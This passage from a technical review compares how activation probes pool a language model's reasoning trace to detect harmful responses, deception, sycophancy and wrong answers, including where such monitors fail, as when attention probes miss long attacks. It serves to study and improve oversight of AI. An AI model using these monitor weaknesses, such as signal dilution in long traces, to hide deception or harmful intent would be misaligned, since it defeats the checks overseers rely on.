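| 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 13.0 | 9.9 |

The five tokens lose nearly all their weight, but the signal-to-noise ratio hardly falls, because the irrelevant scores average out. Mean pooling would have a ratio of only 0.4 at 10,000 tokens. Among traces of the same length, the attention probe would still rank almost every positive trace above every negative one. But a fixed threshold fails as traces get longer. A cut-off of 1.7 works almost perfectly at 1,000 tokens but misses almost every positive trace at 10,000. This fits the result on Gemini, where ordinary attention missed most long attacks but raised no false alarms on long prompts.

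The ranking also fails if tokens share some of the noise. Suppose all scores in a trace shift up or down together, perhaps because of the topic, and this shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 across traces. Neither attention weights nor equal weights can remove it. The AUROC then falls from almost 1 at 1,000 tokens to 0.78 at 10,000 and 0.53 at 100,000.

Training can delay this by making q larger, but each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the advantage that the relevant tokens need. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if ratings stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. q is fixed after training, so a probe's ratings stay within limits as long as the activations do. Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate has especially narrow limits. Even at its maximum advantage of 2, five tokens among 10,000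 would get less than 0.4% of the weight.

Spread-out weights don't always change the result. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer in a language model can map irrelevant tokens to directions that don't affect its answer, and a normalisation step can then restore the size of what remains. A standard attention probe can also use v to cancel the effect of irrelevant tokens, but it has no normalisation step, so its output shrinks as the weights spread out. McKenzie and colleagues found lower scores even for one short request that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

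One remedy is to sharpen the ratings as the text grows. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), attention with a sharpness tuned for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards on, and a setting tuned for 32 failed from 256. Increasing the sharpness with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. If the five tokens start with the advantage of 5 at 1,000 tokens, multiplying the ratings in proportion to ln n would leave them 28% of the weight at 10,000 tokens and 17% at 100,000, so their share would still decline, but much more slowly. Sharpening also can't correct a wrong rating. In the same paper, a network trained on sets of at most 16 items made small rating errors, which became larger than the real differences when thousands of items competed.

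*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with entmax, a function that gives tokens with low ratings a weight of exactly zero. At a medium setting (α = 1.5), a rating advantage of 0.9 is enough for the five tokens to receive all the weight, however long the trace is. This assumes that all irrelevant tokens have the same rating. On a real trace, some of them will have high ratings by chance, and as with max pooling, this happens more often as the number of tokens grows.

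A simpler option is to limit how many activations share the attention weight. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses a window of recent sentences with one activation per sentence, and its probe combines their weighted average with the latest activation. In a window of ten sentences, one that scores 5 higher than each of the others gets 94% of the weight, however long the trace is. Evidence from before the window reaches the probe only if later activations still carry it. Another option is to train on inputs of varying length, as Boppana and colleagues do with random prefixes.

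*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares a one-head attention probe with mean pooling on six models and two safety datasets. Both methods use the same features, which describe each token by how far its activation lies from 600 reference activations. The attention probe was consistently worse, with large gaps in AUROC. Giving both classes equal influence in training helped substantially. On the BeaverTails dataset, the balanced probe came close to mean pooling on short completions but stayed clearly worse on longer ones, even with stronger penalties on large weights.

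Dilution may contribute to that gap but can't fully explain it, because flatter weights bring an attention probe closer to mean pooling, which outperformed it. Dilution could still hurt because the probe's value vector was trained on a more selective average. The probe may also have given weight to the wrong tokens, which is more likely when a completion contains more of them.

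## Which feature does best when all are tested on the same traces?

No summary feature is best in every comparison. In the largest comparison on reasoning traces, averages and maxima over all tokens predicted harmful responses almost equally well, and the final token did much worse. The final token did best on short replies that differ mainly in their last word. In three studies from 2026 that tested several features on the same texts, changing the classifier, the training data or even the number format sometimes affected scores more than changing the feature.

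### Harmful responses from seven reasoning models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Gemma 4 models with 12 and 31 billion. The probes had to predict from the prompt and the trace whether the model's response would be harmful. The test prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection of jailbreaks, toxic requests and harmless borderline cases. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled the responses.

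The team trained probes on four kinds of data. The first puts labelled conversations from an existing dataset into a template that ends with "The above content is". The second does the same with the responses alone, and the third presents the conversations in the model's usual chat format. The fourth is the tested model's own prompts and traces, labelled by what the model went on to write. Seven models and four kinds of data give 28 combinations for each feature.

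| Summary feature | Mean AUROC | Classifier | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.925 | Neural network on each token, maximum in each dimension, linear readout | 12 to 14, skipping the early ones |
| Mean pooling | 0.913 | Gaussian discriminant on the average activation | All |
| Final token | 0.720 | Gaussian discriminant on the last activation | All |

The final token did worse than both other features in all 28 combinations. Mean pooling and the final token both use a Gaussian discriminant, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class and compares how well the two distributions fit a new activation. Because they share this classifier, the gap of 0.193 between them is good evidence about the effect of the feature.

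Max pooling's lead of 0.012 is much weaker evidence, because the classifier and the layers also differ. Average pooling beat max pooling in some Gemma combinations. With the first kind of template data, the max-pooled probe scored 0.862 and 0.817 on the two Gemma models, compared with 0.928 to 0.960 on the other five.

Another experiment shows how much the classifier matters. On three Qwen3 models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues kept max pooling but simplified what came before it:

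| Model | Neural network on each token | Linear layer on each token | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.944 |

Removing the learned layers reduced performance by 0.015 to 0.075, more than the difference between max and mean pooling. A linear layer recovered most of the lost performance with about a quarter of the parameters.

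They also replaced the maximum with learned attention weights and left the rest of the probe unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of the feature. On WildGuardMix, the attention version scored within 0.005 of max pooling for three of four models. On Aegis, a safety dataset the probes had not trained on, it scored 0.058 higher than max pooling for the Llama model and about the same for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. But for Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 0.725 with max pooling to 0.471 with attention. That probe had the best validation loss of the four attention probes, so validation loss did not predict its poor result on Aegis.

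### A rounding error that looked like dilution

An earlier version of the study reported instead that average pooling was close to chance and called max pooling essential. Across the 16 combinations in its main table, the mean AUROC was 0.48 for average pooling, 0.53 for the final token and 0.94 for max pooling. Chrabąszcz and colleagues later traced the failure of average pooling to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only about two to three significant digits.

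A Gaussian discriminant computes one score per class. Here both scores contain a term in the thousands, and the classification depends on a difference of about 1 between them. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart between 2,048 and 4,096, and 64 apart near 10,000. Any score between 2,992 and 3,008 therefore rounds to one of those two numbers. Scores of 3,002 and 3,003.5 both round to 3,008, so their difference of 1.5 becomes 0. Scores of 2,999.4 and 3,000.6 round to 2,992 and 3,008, so their difference of 1.2 becomes 16. Average pooling recovered in float32, the usual 32-bit format, where neighbouring numbers near 3,000 differ by only about 0.0002.

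The same error can explain the unstable graphs in the earlier version. When a new token slightly changes the running average, one class score may cross a rounding boundary while the other doesn't. The difference between the scores can then jump from 0 to 16, which moves a layer's probability from 0.5 to almost 1. The earlier version attributed these oscillations to averaging. In the corrected version, the average and the maximum give stable graphs, and only the single-token readout is unstable.

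Dilution cannot explain the earlier version's wrong result, although the argument was convincing. The earlier version argued that the signal appears at few tokens and disappears in an average over many neutral ones. But dilution can only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, and one of the reported averages was 0.316, seven standard errors below chance. A score that low means the probe ranks cases backwards.

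The error didn't affect max pooling because its classifier doesn't subtract two huge numbers. The comparison therefore tested two computations with different numerical weaknesses, although it appeared to test two features. Rescoring a few traces in float32 would have exposed the problem. Computing the difference algebraically before rounding is safer still. When both classes share a covariance matrix, this difference is a linear score, w·h + b.

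### Features computed from the score over time

A running readout gives a series of scores, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a probe trajectory. After every token, they apply the readout to the highest value seen so far in each dimension. The score can fall even though these maxima never decrease, because some readout weights are negative.

The usual static probe uses only the last score, so it gives the same result for a trace with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 as for one with 0.3 throughout. The first trace drops 0.6 below its peak and ends at a third of its maximum, while the second never drops.

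Chrabąszcz and colleagues compute 55 such features from the prompt and the trace, including means for each third of the trace, slopes, the jump where the prompt ends, the share of tokens scoring above 0.7, and how often the score crosses its own mean. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses these features to classify the trace. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained on WildGuardMix templates.

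| Model | WildGuardMix, static | WildGuardMix, trajectory | Aegis, static | Aegis, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.726 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.720 | 0.786 |
| Llama 8B | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.816 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.462 | 0.835 |

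Trajectory features help most where the static probe does poorly. The team trained probes on each of four safety datasets and tested them on all four, which gives 112 combinations across the seven models. In the 34 combinations where the static probe scored below 0.70, trajectory features always helped, adding 0.217 on average. Where it scored between 0.70 and 0.80, they added 0.068. Above 0.80, the average gain was zero, with 17 significant improvements and 14 significant losses.

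Some of this gain may come from better labels. The static probe is trained on template texts with the dataset's labels, while the trajectory classifier is trained on the model's own traces, labelled by how the model actually behaved. A fairer baseline would use the behaviour labels to refit the static probe's readout or layer weights.

The exact choice of features matters less. Catch22, a public library of general time-series features, did about as well as the 55 hand-designed features on WildGuardMix and better on Aegis for five of the seven models.

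The trajectory classifier's benefit over the static probe is uncertain for traces that look safe but lead to a harmful response. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the static probe detected 38.4% of 508 such cases and the trajectory classifier detected 42.1%, but the difference is not significant.

#### Why the mathematics results didn't transfer

For mathematics, the probes were trained on worked solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset that marks errors in reasoning steps, then tested on predicting whether the tested model's own answer would be wrong. This was much harder than predicting harmfulness. The static probes scored 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.31 to 0.76 on the easier GSM8K.

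Trajectory features added 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH when the classifier was trained and tested on parts of the same dataset. Within MATH, they also added an average of 0.063 when the test subject was absent from training. The gain was positive in 38 of 49 cases but significant in only eight, seven of them from Gemma 4 12B.

Transfer between the two datasets mostly failed. For the five Qwen and Llama models, the trajectory classifier did not improve on the static probe in either direction, and on GSM8K it was substantially worse. For the two Gemma models, whose static probes were the weakest on GSM8K, it improved on the static probe by 0.243 and 0.566. An earlier draft showed the opposite ordering because its classifiers were trained on part of the evaluation set and only the best of three was kept for each case.

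Across the seven models, the gain on GSM8K (the trajectory score minus the static score) has a correlation of −0.93 with the static score. Chrabąszcz and colleagues see the same pattern as in the safety data, but some negative correlation is built into the calculation because the static score is subtracted to get the gain. If every trajectory classifier scored 0.80, the correlation would be exactly −1.

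The most influential features also differ by task, with no overlap between the top ten for harmfulness and the top ten for mathematics. For harmfulness, they mainly describe where the score ends up, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to the maximum. This makes sense if a model can reason about a harmful request and then refuse it. For mathematics, they describe instability, such as how often the score crosses its mean and how much its rate of change varies. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret these as signs of erratic reasoning.

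Trace length could produce the same pattern. A score that crosses its mean four times has a crossing rate of 1% in a 400-token trace but 0.1% in a 4,000-token one. The team removed the token count from the features, but a rate like this can still reveal it. A quarter of the mathematics traces have fewer than 415 tokens, and another quarter have more than 2,572.

The results on partial traces fit a length effect. The mathematics classifier reached 0.857 on the first 5% of each trace, but only 0.777 on the first 50 tokens, where nearly all the inputs are the same length. Chrabąszcz and colleagues reject a length effect, partly because the static probe also got worse with fixed token limits, and think the signal lies mostly in long traces. A classifier that used only length would test the two explanations more directly.

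### Covariance pooling and forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire and Eternis compared mean and attention pooling with covariance pooling, which records how pairs of features vary together. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future events, and predicted whether each forecast would prove correct.

Covariance pooling projects every activation onto two sets of k learned directions, l₁ to l_k and r₁ to r_k. It multiplies each projection from the first set by each projection from the second and averages every product over the T tokens:

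C_ij = (1/T) Σ (l_i·h_t)(r_j·h_t)

A linear readout then computes a score from the k² averages. Sarfati and colleagues used k = 64 on this model. With activations of 4,096 numbers, that gives the probe 528,385 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the mean.

Covariance pooling can detect which coordinates are active together, information that averaging loses. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same mean as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the average product of the two coordinates is 0.5 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

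Covariance pooling also gives strong tokens more influence, because a projection of 8 is squared and contributes 64. In the earlier 10,000-token example, if l and r are the same direction, the five tokens shifted by 8 have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3, compared with 0.4 for the plain mean. A shift of 0.05 on every token has a ratio of 0.18, compared with 5 for the mean. Covariance pooling is therefore better suited to a few strong tokens than to a faint shift across the whole trace.

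Sarfati and colleagues trained all three probes with the same procedure on all 36 layers. Each probe pooled the prompt and the trace up to one of seven points, from the opening marker of the reasoning to its closing marker. The test set had 302 questions with ten forecasts each.

Covariance pooling and attention ranked forecasts almost equally well. They differed mainly in calibration, the match between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. For example, when the model gave forecasts a confidence of about 0.75, only 44% were right, a gap of 0.31. The attention probes were persistently overconfident, and the covariance probes much less so.

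The team then chose a covariance probe on layer 21. On the same test, it ranked forecasts as well as the confidence the model stated in its answer did, but its ECE was less than half as large. It was also better calibrated than the stated confidence on two collections of news and sports questions from other sources, with an ECE of 0.064 compared with 0.089 on one and 0.140 compared with 0.178 on the other.

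Better calibration is a weak reason to prefer covariance pooling. Dividing all of a probe's scores by one number fitted on validation data can reduce overconfidence without changing their ranking, but the comparison didn't include this step. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have used the test questions to choose the winning probe from 756 combinations of pooling, layer and position. That would bias the test results in its favour, so the two outside collections are a fairer test.

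This task also provides little evidence about how to summarise reasoning, because probes using only activations up to the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the selected probe at the end of the trace. Much of the information the probes use must therefore be available in the question and the news articles before the reasoning starts.

#### Answers that leak into the trace

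The same team repeated the test on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general models with no special training for forecasting. The probes trained on 11,835 traces, and 1,930 others served to choose the pooling and the layer. A different feature appears as the main result for each model:

| Model | Selected probe | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
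| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Covariance, layer 21 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, higher than the mean probe's, but the two were trained differently. The mean probe could train for up to 80 passes through the data, and the covariance probe for only three. Because their batch sizes also differed, this amounts to up to about 3,700 updates for the mean probe and 1,100 for the covariance probe.

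Models often draft the answer or its probability before the final answer block, so cutting each trace there doesn't remove every direct clue. Sarfati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on traces without these clues. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of 2,960 test traces had a usable stated confidence and no drafted answer. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of the model's stated confidence, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so the probe may not rank forecasts better. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed traces that stated a probability during the reasoning. On the remaining 1,747, the probe's lead was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

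Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, and trace length did not explain the GLM-4.5-Air result. These controls support the comparison between probes and stated confidence, but they don't show which form of pooling benefits most from a leaked answer.

### Two estimators and three ways to pool

Bajwa and Poesio varied both the pooling and the estimator, the method that finds the probe's direction. One estimator subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples, and the other is logistic regression. They combined each estimator with last-token and mean pooling, and also tested an attention probe trained with the logistic loss.

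All tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The three targets were deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The table gives AUROCs on test data from a different source or subject than the training data.

| Test | Difference of means, last | Difference of means, mean | Logistic regression, last | Logistic regression, mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
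| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On the role-play test, the better feature depends on the estimator. Mean pooling beats the last token by 0.152 with logistic regression, but with the difference of means the last token is ahead by 0.015, which is well within the uncertainty. Someone who tested only one estimator could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about pooling.

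For each of the other two targets, the same feature is best with both estimators. For high-stakes conversations it is the mean, as you would expect if the evidence is spread over the conversation. For sycophancy it is the last token. The replies follow a template such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", and the sycophantic and candid versions differ only in the answer at the end. Attention can find this token by itself. In one example, it gave the repeated answer 38% of the weight.

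Attention did worse when the test data differed strongly from the training data. On held-out texts from the training distribution, it had an AUROC of 1.000 for deception and 0.996 for high stakes. It scored below logistic regression with mean pooling by 0.049 on role-play and by 0.019 on real high-stakes conversations.

A probe with a slightly higher AUROC can also detect fewer positive cases at a realistic alarm threshold. On high-stakes conversations, the attention probe detected 7.3% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, while logistic regression with mean pooling detected 5.1%, despite its higher AUROC. On sycophancy, the difference-of-means probe at the last token detected 20.0%, and no other probe exceeded 5.2%.

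### Which comparisons isolate the feature

A comparison isolates the summary feature only if the texts, labels, classifier, layers and training procedure stay the same. Some of the comparisons come close:

| Comparison | Result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or final token, Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Mean better by 0.193 | Nothing major |
| Attention or maximum, Chrabąszcz and colleagues | No consistent winner | Nothing major |
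| Maximum or mean, Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Maximum better by 0.012 | Classifier and layers |
| Covariance or attention on Eternis-Forecaster, Sarfati and colleagues | Similar ranking, covariance better calibrated | Number of learned weights |
| Covariance or mean on GLM-4.7-Flash, Sarfati and colleagues | Covariance better by 0.022 | Layer and training time |
| Mean or last token, Bajwa and Poesio | Depends on target and estimator | Nothing major |
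| Attention or mean, Bajwa and Poesio | Depends on target | Optimiser and penalty on large weights |

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the probes predict. In a separate test, Sarfati and colleagues used activations just before the first boxed answer to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve competition mathematics problems. The last token did best on validation data for both versions of the model they tested, and probes using it reached AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.929. At that token the model is about to write its answer, whereas the last trace token before a harmful response may only signal that the reasoning has ended.

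Mean pooling may do worse on long traces than these short ones suggest. Half of the harmfulness traces had fewer than about 600 tokens, the sycophancy replies had only about a dozen, and the mathematics solutions had at most 3,000. If five tokens have a shift of 8 and the noise is independent, mean pooling would have an AUROC of 0.88 at 600 tokens but 0.61 at 10,000. The near tie between mean and max pooling may therefore not hold for a model that writes 20,000 tokens.

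Bajwa and Poesio used the same layer for all five probes, but they chose the one that worked best for the difference of means with mean pooling. This gives mean pooling an advantage, so the last token's win on sycophancy is more convincing than its losses elsewhere.

The training data can put the final token at a disadvantage. With the template data of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, a final-token probe trains on the word "is" at the end of the template but is then used to classify the end of a reasoning trace. An average is less sensitive to this change because it includes many ordinary words in both the templates and the traces. But the mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because the final token also did worse in all seven models when the probes trained on the models' own traces.

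## How many labelled traces does each feature need?

No study gives a minimum number of labelled traces for each summary feature, but several offer partial evidence. A linear probe on one pooled vector can work with ten or fewer positive examples if the signal is strong. An attention probe usually needs more data and often does worse when positives are rare. But diluting the signal can increase the number of traces needed far more than adding a few thousand parameters does.

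### Ten million tokens, a thousand labels

A researcher with 1,000 traces of 10,000 tokens has ten million activations at each layer but only 1,000 labels. Copying each label to every token of its trace makes ten million training examples, but examples from the same trace also share a question, a topic and much of their context. If the scores of any two tokens in a trace have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average score, n tokens are worth only

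n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With a correlation of 0.1, a trace of 10,000 tokens is worth about ten, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is worth two.

Traces that answer the same question are also correlated. The 1,000 traces may be ten attempts at each of 100 questions. If attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them carry about as much information as 1.8 independent traces, and the whole set carries about as much as 180. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling questions, as in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Resampling tokens or traces would make the intervals too narrow.

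### Splitting by question

Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly in 90% of attempts and the other half correctly in 10%. A probe that has only memorised which questions are easy will reach an AUROC of 0.90 on new attempts at the same questions, without any information about the reasoning. On new questions, its AUROC will be 0.5.

All traces from one question should go into either the training set or the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides each task's questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) also applies this rule when calibrating and choosing thresholds, because differently worded traces from the same question can still share an answer format and clues about difficulty.

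This rule is easy to break by accident. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), each question had a first attempt and a retry, and an early version of the code could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A feature based on the question's words then let the classifier identify the question.

A leak can also change which method looks best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. The table gives AUROCs for a small neural network that reads activations and for a perturbation-based detector, each tested on a random split and on a split that keeps each person's questions together.

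| Model | Neural probe, split by person | Neural probe, random split | Perturbation, split by person | Perturbation, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The random split raised the neural probe's score by 0.14 to 0.19 and the perturbation method's by at most 0.03. On Mistral, this reversed the ranking of the two methods. A comparison of summary features could also rank them wrongly if one feature makes the question easier to recognise.

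In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of wrong trace from Qwen3-4B, those that a single step had made unrecoverable and those from which the model could still have reached the right answer. Their probe mistook the unrecoverable kind for correct answers more often. When they split the data by problem, the difference was 0.037 after controls, below the minimum of 0.08 they had set in advance. When they split it by trace, 97.6% of validation traces shared a problem with the training set, and the difference grew to 0.085. This leak would have made a negligible difference look like a finding. The overall AUROC was almost no help in detecting it, because it barely changed between the two splits.

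Leaks can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24%, because each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

Splitting the data by problem sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which detects corrupted reasoning, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. The scores were already near perfect, so leakage could have raised them only slightly.

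Splitting by question prevents memorisation, but a probe can still learn to detect that a new question is hard. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) addresses this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. It uses 5,632 samples from 22 problems and subtracts each problem's mean activation. It then trains a probe on some problems and ranks the answers within each remaining problem. This check needs many attempts per problem, and only problems with both right and wrong answers count.

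### Parameters and storage

The number of learned values in a probe and the amount of data a researcher has to store both depend on the summary feature. The table assumes activations of 4,096 numbers, traces of 10,000 tokens and 16 bits (two bytes) per number.

| Feature | Learned values | Storage per trace and layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, final token or one chosen token | 4,097 | 8 KB |
| Maximum in each dimension | 4,097 | 8 KB |
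| Maximum or softmax over token scores | 4,097 | 82 MB |
| Attention, one head | 8,193 | 82 MB |
| Attention, eight heads | 65,537 | 82 MB |

A fixed rule such as the mean lets the researcher pool each trace once and discard its tokens. Attention pooling needs every token throughout training because its weights keep changing. Taking the maximum token score also needs every token, because the highest-scoring token depends on the probe's direction.

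For 1,000 traces, storing every token takes 82 GB at one layer and 2.6 TB at 32 layers. Storing one pooled vector per trace takes 8 MB at one layer and 262 MB at 32. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, and at that price 2.6 TB would cost about $63 a month. Loading the data repeatedly is a bigger problem than storing it, as Kramár and colleagues found when they trained on long prompts.

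A compromise is to store one average activation vector per reasoning step. A trace with 100 steps then takes 0.8 MB, and an attention probe can still learn how much to weight each step. However, averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only one token in a step.

### Making do with fewer labels

A linear probe with 4,097 learned values can almost always separate up to 4,097 training traces perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect training score on 1,000 traces is therefore no evidence of a signal.

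Regularisation reduces this overfitting by penalising large weights. As the penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression approaches the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. This difference can still be noisy, but computing it doesn't involve searching for a direction that happens to separate the training examples.

Strong penalties often help. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested three penalties and four pooling methods on code samples, using cross-validation that kept related samples together. The strongest penalty performed best for all five models, so an even stronger one might have done better. The selected pooling method was always the maximum or the maximum over a sliding window, perhaps because a security flaw occupies only a few tokens.

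Shrinking the activations before training can also reduce the data needed. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions in which they vary most. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* keeps at most 128 directions, and Sun and colleagues predicted errors slightly better after reducing activations to the same number. But the method ignores the labels, so it can discard a signal that varies little.

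*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also reduces the number of dimensions, by replacing each activation with its distances to reference examples. In predicting whether a mathematics solution would be correct, a probe using 300 distances had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.779 for one using ordinary activations. The distances drew on all layers and the ordinary probe on only one, so the gain may not come from having fewer dimensions.

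### Signal strength against parameter count

A simple model shows how labels, dimensions and signal strength interact. Suppose the mean activations of positive and negative traces are Δ standard deviations apart, with independent noise in each of d dimensions. A researcher estimates the class-mean direction from n traces per class. On new traces, the two classes' scores are then separated by about

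Δ / √(1 + 2d/(nΔ²))

standard deviations. The first two rows of the table show the resulting AUROCs for a difference of 3, with and without reducing the activations to 128 dimensions that keep the whole signal. The last two rows return to the invented trace of 10,000 tokens in which five tokens have a shift of 8.

| Feature | 10 traces per class | 100 per class | 500 per class | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
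| Difference of 3, 4,096 dimensions | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Difference of 3, 128 dimensions | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One of the five strong tokens, 4,096 dimensions | 0.94 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Mean of all 10,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Although the probes in the last two rows have the same number of learned values, the one that reads a strong token does well with 20 labelled traces, while the one that reads the mean is still close to chance with 1,000. Dilution makes the right direction much harder to estimate from the mean, and it also limits the mean to a score of 0.61, however many labels there are. An attention probe has twice as many learned values, but it could do better if it had enough labels to learn which tokens matter.

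Real activations don't have independent noise of equal size in every dimension, so a researcher can't use the table to decide how many traces to collect. Average pooling did poorly for Finke and colleagues even with about 250,000 training stories, though longer training might have helped.

### A handful of positive examples

A developer studying a rare behaviour such as deception may have thousands of ordinary traces but only three in which the model deceived someone. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested how well probes work in this situation on two tasks. In the first, the probe had to detect spam in emails read by Gemma 2 9B. In the second, it had to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B to questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The second task used only examples for which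 the model knew the right answer.

The researchers tested 13 probes. Twelve combined one of three probe types with one of four aggregations. The types were linear probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features, and probes that measure an activation's similarity to each class's mean. The aggregations were the mean, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted average. The thirteenth was an attention probe. They trained each probe on a balanced set and on a set with the same few positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty), then tested it on balanced data.

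The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

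Extra negative examples help most when positives are very scarce. The probe can learn from them how ordinary activations vary, which it can't learn from a handful of examples. The benefit didn't clearly extend to text messages. When spam probes trained on 1 to 10 positive emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

Adding synthetic positives also helped. GPT-4o mini wrote new spam emails from the real ones, and doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the best five probes, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger generally hurt, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Class-mean probes got much worse, since some of the generated emails were very similar to each other and many similar emails can shift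 the mean. The sparse autoencoder probes kept improving.

The study doesn't settle which aggregation needs the fewest positive examples, because it shows the scores of individual probes only in graphs and doesn't rank the four aggregations in its text. It reports that attention had a lower AUROC on the imbalanced spam data but often had high recall after balanced training. The linear and sparse autoencoder probes were trained with equal total weight on each class, but the listed settings for the attention probe include no such weighting. This difference may explain part of attention's lower AUROC. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, and emails are much shorter than most reasoning traces.

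Synthetic data and real examples can also complement each other. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe trained on synthetic conversations by adding only 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' templates also reduce the need for new labels by reusing texts that already have them.

### Why attention lost to the mean

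Rare positives may also explain why attention did worse than mean pooling in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which trained its safety probes on only 600 prompts per dataset. Unsafe completions were rare for most models. According to the paper, an attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as how to classify them. If few training examples are unsafe, the probe has little data from which to learn which tokens reveal danger. At an unsafe rate of 2%, for example, a training batch of 64 completions contains 1.3 unsafe ones on average, and 27% of batches contain none.

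Class balancing helped the attention probe but not the mean-pooled probe overall, which supports this explanation. It didn't close the gap, though, so rare labels can't be the whole cause.

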